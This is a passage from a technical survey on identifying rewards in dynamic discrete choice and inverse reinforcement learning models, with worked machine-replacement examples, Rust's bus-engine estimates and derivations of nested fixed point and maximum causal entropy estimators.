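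The most worrying assumption is that the reward stays the same. An improved machine may also run faster, and the observer would then wrongly attribute the change in profit to state values. Such a change might make the equations inconsistent, but with only one more equation than needed, some changes would go undetected. Cao and colleagues also warn that environments can be too similar in practice. The equations are then nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

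### What the agent believes about transitions

All these methods use P, but the owner chooses according to what the owner expects to happen. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, that the agent's beliefs match the actual transition probabilities. The observer can then estimate P from the record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption.

Suppose new machines always wear out after one period of use, but owners think half of them will stay new. Replacing earns nothing and the choice probabilities are as before. An observer who uses the true transitions infers that running a new machine earns 2.21, when it earns 1.80. The owners keep new machines partly because they are too optimistic about next period, and the observer wrongly attributes the effect of that optimism to the current payoff. The inferred payoff for a worn machine is still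 correct, because the owners have the right beliefs about what happens to it.

Better data on transitions would only make the observer more confident in the wrong P. The observer can't detect the mistake from choices either, because both combinations of beliefs and payoffs fit them perfectly. Surveying owners about how long they expect machines to last would be more useful.

If the reward is known, the observer can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. It is reasonable to assume that the server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the choices carry information about how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. The researchers still had to restrict the form of these beliefs because choices alone don't determine them. In the two-state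 machine, for example, the observer would have to infer four transition probabilities from only two free choice probabilities.

### Where the discount factor comes from

Most researchers pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, and treat it as known. If we anchor replacement at zero and leave β open, the three steps give

r(new, keep) = 1.386 + 0.916β and r(worn, keep) = 0.916β.

Every β from 0 up to 1 gives a reward that fits perfectly, so an anchor doesn't help identify β. One more fact about payoffs would identify it. For example, if the observer learned that running a worn machine earns 0.55 more than replacing it, β would have to be 0.6.

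Abbring and Daljord study a common assumption called an *exclusion restriction*, under which an action's current payoff is the same in two states even though the future differs between them. Suppose two students would get the same use from a textbook this term, but one expects a new edition to destroy its resale value. If that student is only slightly less likely to buy the book, the students must give little weight to money next term. Abbring and Daljord mention similar reasoning in studies of textbooks, game consoles and green technology.

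Abbring and Daljord prove that one such restriction in general only narrows β down to a finite set, once values very close to 1 are excluded, although many researchers had believed it would determine β. Several values can remain because distant consequences depend on higher powers of β. Suppose two states differ by a gain of 1 next period and a loss of 1 in the period after. The effect on today's log-odds is β − β², so an observed effect of 0.16 fits both β = 0.2 and β = 0.8. Only one value fits in some important cases, including problems where an action ends the process or resets it, as replacing a machine does.

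Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can refute them. Suppose an observer assumes that a machine earns the same whether it is new or worn. In the two formulas above, the payoffs differ by 1.386 at every β, so the assumption must be wrong if the anchor is right. Several restrictions together are a stronger test, because the true β has to satisfy all of them.

People may also give the present extra weight beyond ordinary discounting. A model of this present bias has two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

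Komarova and colleagues instead use the form of the reward to identify the discount factor β. They prove that if payoffs are linear in a limited number of coefficients, choices identify both β and the coefficients in all but exceptional cases. Their β doesn't depend on how the researcher normalises the payoffs, although the payoff coefficients do. Using data on American cement producers, they estimated β with reasonable precision, along with a fixed operating cost and 25 costs of entering, leaving or changing capacity. Operating and entry costs were generally higher after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which agrees with an earlier study of the same data.

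However, β can depend heavily on the form of the reward. For the machine, suppose that replacing earns nothing. The two formulas then give β = 0.50 if a worn machine earns a quarter as much as a new one, and β = 0.76 if it earns a third as much. If it earns half as much, no β below 1 fits. Abbring and Daljord object that such formulas often lack an economic justification. They prefer exclusion restrictions because a researcher can defend them with facts about the setting.

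Both approaches also need a known distribution for the shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the distribution is not fixed in advance, a range of discount factors remains possible, even with a formula for the reward. That range covers every value from 0 to 1 if the researcher assumes only that the shocks are continuous and independent over time given the state.

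## Which predictions depend on the normalisation

Whether a wrong anchor matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward in the equivalence class, while others can change direction under a different normalisation.

### Adding a known amount to payoffs

Two rewards, r and r̃, that fit the same choices under the transition law P differ by potential shaping. Now add a known amount g(s,a) to the payoffs in both, such as a subsidy for replacing worn machines, and leave the transitions alone:

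r̃(s,a) + g(s,a) = [r(s,a) + g(s,a)] + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a].

The new rewards differ by the same potential as the old ones. Potential shaping doesn't change the softmax policy, so both new rewards predict the same response. This is why the payment of 0.5 per replacement had the same effect whichever level we chose for the reward.

The owner's gain from the subsidy is also the same under each reward. Shaping adds Φ(s) to the value of state s both before and after the subsidy, so Φ(s) cancels when we subtract one value from the other.

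The same argument applies when one of several actions is banned. The shaping proof holds for any set of available actions, so the rewards for the remaining actions still differ by a potential.

The researcher has to know g without using the estimated reward. If a government pays half the cost of every replacement, the size of the subsidy depends on the replacement cost, which differs across the fitted rewards. The table below gives the predicted replacement rates for new and worn machines under this policy and under a change in durability, which we discuss next. Before either change, all four rewards give replacement rates of 20% for new machines and 50% for worn ones.

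| Reward | Half the replacement cost paid | Machines more durable |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing earns 0 | 20%, 50% | 16%, 58% |
| Replacing costs 1 | 27%, 60% | 16%, 58% |
| Keeping earns 0 | 32%, 49% | 22%, 46% |
| Log of the policy | 36%, 59% | 20%, 50% |

The first two rewards differ only by a constant. This is usually harmless, but it matters here because halving leaves a reward of 0 unchanged and reduces a reward of 1 to 0.5.

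### Changing how machines wear

Now take the more durable machines from before, where a new one stays new half the time if kept. Call the new transition law P', and write E_P and E_P' for expectations under the two laws. The shaping term in r̃ still contains the old law. We can split it into a shaping term for the new law and a remainder:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E_P'[Φ(s')|s,a] + β ( E_P'[Φ(s')|s,a] − E_P[Φ(s')|s,a] ).

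The terms in Φ before the bracket have no effect on behaviour under P'. The bracket is a real difference in payoffs and generally varies with the action. econirl gives the same explanation of why two rewards that fit one policy can imply different policies when transitions change.

The improvement changes the transition probabilities only for keeping a new machine, so the remainder is 0.9 × 0.5 × [Φ(new) − Φ(worn)] for that choice and zero for the others. The potential that turns the "replacing earns 0" reward into the "keeping earns 0" reward is 1.39 lower for a new machine than for a worn one. After the improvement, the "keeping earns 0" reward is therefore equivalent to the "replacing earns 0" reward with 0.62 subtracted from the payoff for keeping a new machine.

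Solving the soft Bellman equation again gives the last column of the table. Under the reward with replacement at zero, a new machine was worth 0.92 more than a worn one, so owners benefit when machines last longer. They keep new machines more often, and they replace worn ones more often because the replacement will last longer. Under the reward with keeping at zero, owners would rather have a worn machine, which they can trade in at a profit, so they are worse off when machines last longer. They keep new machines less often and replace worn ones less often.

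The log-policy reward predicts no change, because it gives every state a value of zero and so it makes no difference which state comes next.

The predicted change in welfare also depends on the normalisation. An owner with a new machine gains 2.07 from the improvement under the first reward, loses 1.00 under the "keeping earns 0" reward, and gains nothing under the log-policy reward.

### A test for other counterfactuals

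*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a general test for whether a prediction depends on the normalisation, building on earlier results about particular cases. Victor Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that the prediction is unique when known amounts are added to payoffs in finite-horizon problems with two actions. In 2014, Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, extended this to infinite horizons and showed that predictions generally aren't unique when transitions change.

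The test starts from the fact that one action's payoffs determine all the others. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I for the identity matrix, and r_a for the list of payoffs from action a in every state. For any reference action b,

r_a = M_a r_b + a term the observer can compute, where M_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_b)⁻¹.

If only the transitions change, all rewards in the class predict the same behaviour if and only if every M_a stays the same. In terms of potentials, each shaping term under the old transitions must also be a shaping term under the new ones, possibly with a different potential. No change in the transitions of the two-state machine satisfies this condition.

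Changes to payoffs have a short list of safe cases. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, among linear changes, only three kinds give a unique prediction whatever the transitions are:

- adding known amounts, which can differ by state and action
- multiplying the whole reward by one number
- adding the same amount to every payoff, even if that amount depends on the reward.

Predictions about any other change are independent of the normalisation only if the transitions meet certain conditions. Cutting one action's cost by a percentage does not qualify, because the same percentage would have to apply to every other action in that state. Adding a new action qualifies only if its payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing actions.

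Two rewards can predict the same behaviour after a change in payoffs but disagree about its effect on welfare. If the rewards differ by a potential Φ, doubling every payoff makes them differ by 2Φ. They still predict the same new policy, but their estimates of the owner's gain in state s differ by Φ(s).

The test also applies to Rust's demand curve for engines. Suppose we read the curve as showing the effect of percentage rises in replacement cost, perhaps because mechanics' wages went up. If that cost could vary with mileage, the choices alone don't determine the curve, which also depends on Rust's assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage. The effect of a rise of a known number of dollars wouldn't depend on that assumption, as long as we also knew σ in dollars.

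Many studies predict the effect of a change in the volatility of demand or prices. These predictions can be independent of the normalisation, even though predictions under changed transitions generally aren't. Economists usually assume that payoffs consist of a measured part, such as revenue, and a fixed cost that doesn't depend on market conditions. If market conditions vary enough, choices identify how strongly the agent responds to the measured part, and only the fixed costs remain ambiguous. Firms don't control the market, so changing how it moves affects only the identified part, and the prediction is unique if payoffs have the assumed form.

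### Entry subsidies and farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The firm pays an entry cost of 9 and a fixed cost of 5.5 per period while active, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. An economist who sees only the firm's choices and variable profits has to assume a value for one of these numbers, and usually sets either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

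| | True values | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| After an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| After a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

In the true model, a 10% cut in the entry cost is equivalent to a subsidy of 0.9. In the model without scrap value, firms leave the market with nothing, so entry must be slightly profitable to account for why they enter, which makes the entry cost negative. Cutting a negative cost by 10% amounts to a tax, so predicted entry falls. The model without fixed costs makes being active too attractive, and offsets this with enormous entry costs and payments to the firm when it exits. A 10% cut is then worth more than 11, and the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave at every opportunity.

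They found the same pattern in data on American farmland. Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or does something else with it, such as leaving it fallow or using it as pasture. The usual estimator sets the switching cost of "no crops" to zero, however long the field has been out of use. A second estimator drops this assumption and uses the resale price of land as a measure of the state value V. This requires land prices to reflect what a field is worth to its owner, but it let the researchers test whether the switching costs were all zero, and they rejected that hypothesis.

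The two estimators gave quite different planting costs. With the zeros, the estimated cost of planting crops was $722 an acre if the field had crops the year before and $2,584 if it did not. With land prices, the figures were $1,229 and $1,119, so planting was slightly cheaper after a year without crops, as one would expect if the soil recovers.

Both estimators gave a long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns of 0.57, meaning that a lasting 10% rise in returns would increase cropland by roughly 5.7%. This prediction doesn't depend on the switching costs because returns are a measured part of the payoff.

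To imitate a fertiliser tax, the researchers then made planting crops two years running costlier by a tenth of what a year's rest saves. The estimator with land prices predicted that cropland would fall by 16%, while the estimator with the zeros predicted a rise of 32%. The second estimator's results implied that a year's rest makes planting more expensive, so the saving was negative and the tax became a subsidy.

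I find this more worrying than the simulation because the zeros are a standard assumption, not one chosen to make a point, and the model that used them fitted the planting decisions.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

When a prediction isn't unique, a researcher can still work out how much it varies among plausible rewards. Suppose the observer of the machines doesn't know the disposal fee on a worn machine, but is confident that replacing a worn one costs between 0 and 0.5 more than replacing a new one. The predictions for the improvement in durability are then narrow enough to be useful, with owners replacing between 14% and 16% of new machines and between 58% and 62% of worn ones.

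A weaker assumption is still enough to predict the direction in which replacement rates change. If a new machine is worth at least as much to its owner as a worn one, the improvement can't raise the replacement rate for new machines above 20% or lower the rate for worn ones below 50%.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The researcher lists restrictions, such as positive entry costs or profits that rise with demand. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest values of the outcome across all rewards that satisfy these restrictions and fit the observed choices. The method also gives confidence intervals that allow for sampling error in the choice probabilities.

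Mild restrictions can rule out a standard normalisation. In the entry example, setting the scrap value to zero implied an entry cost of −0.5, so requiring entry costs to be positive rules out that normalisation.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and their coauthors applied the method to a 2007 study by Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout, which compared three ways of subsidising exporters. The original study found that subsidies tied to export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies for the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking still held when Kalouptsidi and her coauthors dropped several of the study's assumptions, including that fixed costs and scrap values are zero. But without the assumption that scrap values are the same in every state, subsidies for starting to export could rank first.

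### Transfer from several environments

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they train an agent in a new environment with a reward learned elsewhere. Demonstrations from several environments narrow down the reward, and if they determine it up to a constant, the agent can use it in any environment. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that transfer often doesn't require determining the reward this precisely.

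Intuitively, their condition is that we would learn nothing more about the reward by also watching an expert in the new environment. Every reward that fits the old environments then gives the right policy in the new one. If the expert's demonstrations would rule out some of those rewards, the ones ruled out must predict the wrong policy there.

To check this without the imaginary expert, the researcher adds the new environment, with its |S| unknown state values, to the linear equations that Cao and colleagues used for two environments. The rank of the system (its number of independent equations) must rise by exactly |S|, so that the added equations determine the new state values without further restricting the reward. With only one observed environment, this condition reduces to M_a staying the same.

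The weaker condition is useful because full identification is sometimes impossible. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what the agent does. As with the worker on alternating shifts, we can't infer from the agent's choices how much it enjoys sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when the state contains such a variable. The unidentified part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in a different climate either, though it would matter if the agent gained some control over the weather.

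One of their tests used a grid in which the wind pushes the agent one step after each move. With experts from four different wind patterns, the reward was still ambiguous, but every remaining candidate gave the right policy under any other pattern. Adding more experts didn't reduce the ambiguity further. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

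Another test used a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward up to a constant would require a rank of 799. Two experts facing different levels of productivity risk gave a rank of only 552, but the transfer condition still held for a third environment with at least fifteen times as much risk as either of the first two. With the added assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the two experts identified it exactly.

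These results assume that the experts share one reward and that we know their policies. They also depend on exact transition probabilities, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. For full identification, the paper gives a safety margin that the researcher can check with estimated transitions.

### Comparing policies in the observed environment

If neither the transitions nor the discount factor changes, a researcher can compare policies without choosing a normalisation, because every reward in the class gives the same differences in value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* takes advantage of this by using the log-policy reward.

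For example, consider a rule that makes owners keep every new machine and replace every worn one. Starting with a new machine, and counting only rewards and not payoff shocks, we get:

| | Replacing earns 0 | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the rule | 11.64 | −4.46 |
| Value of the owners' current policy | 10.00 | −6.10 |
| Difference | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The levels are not meaningful on their own, but every reward that fits gives the correct gain of 1.64. The reward that gave a useless forecast for more durable machines gives the correct answer here because the machines still wear as they did before.

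With real data, the researcher has to estimate the choice probabilities, often with a flexible machine-learning method. Such methods smooth the data to avoid overfitting, which introduces small systematic errors. A *plug-in* estimator treats the estimated probabilities as the true ones, so these errors carry over into the final answer, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for them.

The paper removes most of this error with a correction. Call the policy we want to evaluate π₁, and let hats mark estimates. Q̂ and V̂ are the estimated values of following π₁ with the log-policy reward. The weight ρ̂(s) measures how often π₁ would visit state s, with later visits discounted, relative to how often s appears in the data. The estimator starts with the average of V̂ over the initial states, then adds the average over all recorded transitions of

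ρ̂(s) { w [ log π̂(a|s) + β V̂(s') − Q̂(s,a) ] + w − 1 }, where w = π₁(a|s)/π̂(a|s).

The term in square brackets is the difference between the estimated action value and the reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed. It averages zero if Q̂ is right. Similarly, the term w − 1 corrects for error in the choice probabilities. It averages zero if π̂ is right and otherwise offsets the error in log π̂. The remaining error is mostly products of estimation errors. The product of two small errors is much smaller than either, so the final estimate can be accurate even when the estimates it uses converge slowly. The researcher computes those estimates on one part of the data and applies the correction to another.

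The simulations used a problem with two continuous state variables and four actions, repeated 300 times at each sample size. One task was to value a fixed policy, and the other was to value the policy of an agent who chooses again after a change in the options or the noise. These are the results with 10,000 recorded histories:

| | Bias, plug-in | Bias, corrected | Typical error, plug-in | Typical error, corrected | Coverage of 95% intervals |
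|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Agent who chooses again | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

The correction mattered less in small samples. With 2,500 histories, it reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) for the fixed policy only from 0.120 to 0.118, and the intervals for the other task contained the true value 90% of the time instead of 95%.

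The paper also applies the method to two older economic studies, removing an option in each and predicting what people would choose without it. The first study covers 731 episodes of illness among American workers in 1987. Ruling out doctor visits in the first three days lowers the predicted discounted number of visits by about 0.22 per episode. The second covers 2,104 couples choosing contraception in the 1970s. Ruling out sterilisation hardly changes the predicted number of births, because most of the couples affected switch to temporary methods. Neither prediction depends on the normalisation, since removing an action is one of the safe cases.

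The workers' discounted reward rises by about 0.38 when they can't see a doctor early, but only because this figure leaves out the payoff shocks. A person who chooses well can't gain from losing an option. If we count the shocks as part of the workers' payoff, the restriction makes them worse off, as the regulator's order did for the machine owners.

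## Estimators that solve the decision problem for every candidate reward

So far, the observer has mostly known the choice probabilities exactly. A researcher with only a finite record of choices has to estimate the reward. The most direct way is to guess a reward, work out how someone with that reward would behave, compare that behavior with the record, and improve the guess. Both fields started with methods of this kind.

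### The nested fixed point algorithm

Rust's algorithm starts from a formula r_θ(s,a) for the reward, with unknown parameters θ. It then repeats four steps:

1. Propose values for θ.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the action values Q_θ.
3. Compute the softmax policy π_θ and add up log π_θ(a|s) over all the observed choices. This total is the log-likelihood, and a higher value means a better fit.
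4. Change θ in a direction that raises the log-likelihood, and return to step 2 until no change helps.

The nested fixed point algorithm gets its name because the solution of the soft Bellman equation is a fixed point, and the search for it runs inside the search for θ.

Suppose owners replaced a new machine in 20 of 100 recorded periods and a worn one in 50 of 100. As before, β = 0.9. We set the payoff from replacing to zero, so θ consists of the payoffs from running a new machine and from running a worn one. The table shows three guesses of θ.

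| Running a new machine | Running a worn machine | Replace if new | Replace if worn | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | −138.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 41% | −121.1 |
| 2.21 | 0.82 | 20% | 50% | −119.4 |

The last row is the best fit. With two parameters and two choice probabilities, the algorithm reproduces the observed frequencies exactly and returns the reward we found earlier by inversion. The algorithm is more useful when the formula has fewer parameters than there are free probabilities, because it then pools information across states.

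Step 2 takes most of the computation. Repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation took 44 rounds to cut the error to 1% when β = 0.9, but it takes about 46,000 when β = 0.9999, the value Rust used for monthly decisions. As *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) describes, Rust therefore iterated only until the values were close to the solution and then switched to Newton's method. Each Newton step solves a system of linear equations to find the value of following the current softmax policy forever, then updates the policy. On an IBM PC, two Newton steps solved a 90-state problem in about a minute. They also produced the derivatives used in step 4.

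The transition law is easier to estimate. The probability of a whole history is a product of choice probabilities and transition probabilities, so Rust could estimate the transitions first, without solving the decision problem, and then search for the reward. In a third stage, he estimated both sets of parameters together to get correct standard errors.

### What the bus engines showed

Rust's estimates use groups 1 to 4 of the Madison fleet, which are 67 newer buses and 37 from 1975. The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus stays in its bin or moves up one or two bins. The payoff from keeping an engine at mileage x is −c(x), where c(x) covers maintenance, fuel and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. The payoff from replacing it is −RC − c(0), where RC is the replacement cost.

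Rust estimated the replacement cost RC, whereas some later work treats replacement as an anchor with a known payoff. The 1987 paper instead normalised c(0) and the mean of the shocks to zero, and the variance of the shocks to that of a Gumbel distribution with σ = 1. Setting c(0) to zero is harmless because replacing also incurs c(0), so adding a constant to c lowers every payoff equally.

econirl's *Replications* includes a later simulation design in which replacing earns zero and keeping earns 2 minus a cost that rises with mileage. Adding RC to every payoff in Rust's model gives the same form, so the intercept of 2 is a replacement cost under another name. Both versions keep the assumption, discussed earlier, that this cost is the same at every mileage.

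The main results come from a model in which running costs are proportional to mileage, c(x) = 0.001θx, where x is mileage measured in bins. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly observations | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Replacement cost RC | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Cost coefficient θ | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| Average replacement cost in company records | $9,499 | $7,513 |
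| Implied noise scale σ | $810 | $746 |
| Implied rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |

The last two rows follow from dividing the recorded cost by RC. Rust printed $3.75 for the newer buses, which doesn't match the paper's own estimates. The rows explain why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner than on the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. In the model, running costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which made earlier replacement worthwhile.

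Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, by fitting the same model with β = 0. The forward-looking model fitted significantly better for the newer buses (p = 0.03) and for all the buses together (p = 0.0004). For the 1975 buses, the improvement was just short of significance (p = 0.053). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found that the original program had rounded mileage up instead of down, which distorted the data for months with a replacement. Correcting this barely changed the p-values.

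However, the result depends on the straight-line cost formula. These are the log-likelihoods of the choices for all 104 buses:

| Running costs | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in mileage | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.6 | −261.6 |

With a cubic formula for c, the short-sighted model fits slightly better, and with no restriction on c the two models fit equally well. Rust attributed this to the lack of identification described earlier. The better argument against β = 0 comes from outside the choice data. For the newer buses, the short-sighted model implies that a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, while the forward-looking model implies a difference of $235.

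The discount factor also affects the demand curve. Both versions predict the same number of replacements at the actual price of an engine, but the short-sighted one predicts a much larger change in replacements when the price changes.

No statistical test rejected any of the cost formulas Rust tried, because few buses had run beyond 300,000 miles, where the formulas differ most. Rust therefore asked Zurcher which replacement curves looked right, and Zurcher picked those from the linear and square-root formulas, which level off at a monthly replacement probability of 7% or 8%. His judgment is useful evidence that choice records can't provide, though it relies on Zurcher knowing his own habits.

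The model did less well on a test of whether the shocks are independent over time. If they are, last month's decision shouldn't help predict this month's once we know the mileage. It did help for the newer buses (p = 0.004), though not clearly for the 1975 ones (p = 0.15). Rust suspected lasting differences between individual buses, which the model would wrongly treat as fresh shocks each month.

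### Solving for the reward and the values together

In 2012, Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed computing the same estimates by searching over θ and the action values Q at the same time, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint. Q has to satisfy this constraint only at the end of the search, so the computer doesn't spend time solving the decision problem exactly for bad guesses of θ.

Su and Judd proved that the two methods maximise the same likelihood and return the same estimates. In econirl, for example, both give a replacement cost of 10.0750 and a cost coefficient of 2.2931 on the 1975 buses. The choice between them therefore affects computing time but not the estimated reward.

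Su and Judd reported that constrained optimisation was much faster than the nested method. In 2016, Fedor Iskhakov, Rust and three colleagues replied that Su and Judd had run the nested method only with slow repeated iteration. According to Rawat and Rust, the two methods take roughly the same time once the nested method uses Newton steps, and the nested method is faster in tests with large samples. Rust is a party to this dispute, but the 46,000 rounds calculated above make the explanation plausible. Constrained optimisation also becomes harder in large problems, because the number of constraints grows with the number of states.

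### Taking the fixed point out of the search

The nested method needs much more computation with neural networks. A network may have thousands of parameters, and its likelihood can have many local peaks, so the researcher has to start the search from many points. In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) found a way to do all the time-consuming calculations before the search begins.

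Their estimator starts from choice probabilities estimated directly from the data, so it is partly a two-step method. For the machine, take the replacement probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Let u(s) be the expected payoff for one period in state s under this policy, including the average shock:

u(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − log π(a|s) ], with the sum running over actions.

Compare two owners, one with a new machine and one with a worn one. Next period, the first is 0.3 less likely to have a new machine (0.2 against 0.5), so the expected gap in payoffs is −0.3 times today's, or −0.27 times after discounting. Adding up all future periods gives

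V(new) − V(worn) = (1 − 0.27 + 0.27² − …) [u(new) − u(worn)] = 0.787 [u(new) − u(worn)].

The number 0.787 doesn't depend on the reward. Once we have it, we can find the gap in state values for any candidate reward by multiplication, and check whether the resulting gaps in action value match the observed log-odds.

In general, a weighted sum of state values equals another weighted sum of one-period payoffs. If w is the list of weights on the state values and F is the transition matrix under the estimated policy, the weights λ on the payoffs solve

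λ = w + βF'λ, where F' is the transpose of F.

There is one log-odds condition for every state and every action except a reference action, so finding λ for each condition would take too long in a large problem. Oğuz and Bray therefore combine the conditions into a small number of random weighted sums, slightly more than the number of parameters. They find λ for each sum once, then search for the θ that brings all the sums as close to zero as possible. In their tests, using 1,000 starting points instead of one multiplied the total time by only 7.7.

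The random sums lose some statistical precision, which a second version recovers by using better weights. Both versions require that different parameters imply different gaps in action value. A network flexible enough to add any potential to the reward would violate this condition, so faster computation doesn't remove the need for a normalisation.

The same trick speeds up the original algorithm. With t parameters, computing the gradient of its likelihood normally requires solving t linear systems, one for each parameter's effect on the state values. Oğuz and Bray reduce the t systems to one.

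### Maximum causal entropy as a constrained problem

Machine learning researchers came to a nearly identical estimator from another direction. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the researcher describes each state and action by a list of known features f(s,a), such as whether a road is paved. The expert's *discounted feature total* is

F_E = E[ Σ βᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) ], with the sum running over periods and the average taken over the expert's histories.

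The method looks for the most random policy with the same feature totals. It maximises

E[ −Σ βᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ βᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) ] = F_E,

where both averages are now over histories generated by π. There is no reward yet. To solve the problem, give each feature a Lagrange multiplier and call the list of multipliers θ. The Lagrangian is

E[ Σ βᵗ ( θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ] − θ·F_E.

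For fixed θ, the first term is the objective of an entropy-regularised agent whose reward is θ·f(s,a). We already know that the best policy for this agent is the softmax policy π_θ, and that its value is the average of V_θ(s₀) over starting states. The multipliers are therefore the weights in a reward function. What remains is to choose θ to minimise

D(θ) = E[V_θ(s₀)] − θ·F_E.

To find the gradient, differentiate the log-sum-exp and the definition of Q:

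∂V_θ(s)/∂θ = Σ π_θ(a|s) ∂Q_θ(s,a)/∂θ, and ∂Q_θ(s,a)/∂θ = f(s,a) + β E[ ∂V_θ(s')/∂θ | s,a ].

Substituting the second equation into the first, period after period, adds up the discounted features that the model's own policy collects. Call this total F_θ. The direction that lowers D fastest is then

F_E − F_θ,

the expert's feature totals minus the model's. If the expert uses paved roads more than the model does, the weight on paved roads goes up.

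In the machine example, suppose every owner starts with a new machine, and let the two features be running a new machine and running a worn one. The owners' discounted totals are 3.46 and 2.83. Under a model with both weights at zero, owners replace the machine half the time, and the totals are 2.75 and 2.25. The gradient is therefore 0.71 and 0.58, so both weights rise. The model's totals match the owners' when the weights reach 2.21 and 0.82, the same answer the nested fixed point algorithm gave.

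### The likelihood behind the gradient

The two methods agree here because D is a likelihood in disguise. The softmax formula gives

log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) = θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) + β E[V_θ(sₜ₊₁)|sₜ,aₜ] − V_θ(sₜ).

Multiply this by βᵗ, add up all periods, and average over the expert's histories. The feature terms add up to θ·F_E. The value terms are

E[ Σ ( βᵗ⁺¹ V_θ(sₜ₊₁) − βᵗ V_θ(sₜ) ) ].

The positive term from each period cancels the negative term from the next, which leaves only −E[V_θ(s₀)]. The result is

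E[ Σ βᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ] = θ·F_E − E[V_θ(s₀)] = −D(θ).

Matching discounted feature totals therefore maximises an expected log-likelihood in which a choice in period t has weight βᵗ. With a finite record this holds only approximately, because the states that followed differ from their expected values and the record ends.

This form is easier to optimize because the weighted likelihood is concave in the reward weights, so any peak the search finds is the highest one. The concavity follows from the convexity of V_θ(s₀), which is the maximum over policies of expressions linear in θ. The argument applies only when the reward is linear in known features, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

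The usual likelihood in economics, including Rust's, weights every observed choice equally. Without the factor βᵗ, the value terms no longer cancel. If the model is right, both versions still have the same solution given unlimited data, because the average of log π_θ(a|s) in each state is highest when π_θ equals the true choice probabilities. A θ that achieves this in every state is therefore best under any positive weights.

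In a finite sample, the weighted version makes less use of later choices. With β = 0.9, choices after the first 22 periods have less than a tenth of the total weight, however long the record is. The difference hardly matters for the buses, because with β = 0.9999 a choice made after ten years still has 99% of the weight of the first.

If the model is wrong, the two versions can give different answers even with unlimited data. Suppose an analyst assumes that running a machine earns m whatever its condition, and that replacing one earns nothing. The model then predicts the same replacement probability in both states, so the best m depends on how much weight each state gets. In a long record with equal weights, 38% of the observations are of new machines, and the estimate of m is 0.47. Discounting puts more weight on the early periods, when more machines are new, and raises the estimate to 0.53.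 If the analyst assumed β = 0.5, the same choices would give an estimate of 0.83.

Which error is preferable depends on the purpose. Equal weights give the best fit to the whole record. The weighted version makes the model's feature totals equal the expert's, so if the true reward is linear in those features, the fitted policy earns the same total reward as the expert even when it makes different choices. An engineer imitating an expert would want this guarantee, but an economist has little reason to care more about choices early in the record.

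### One family of methods

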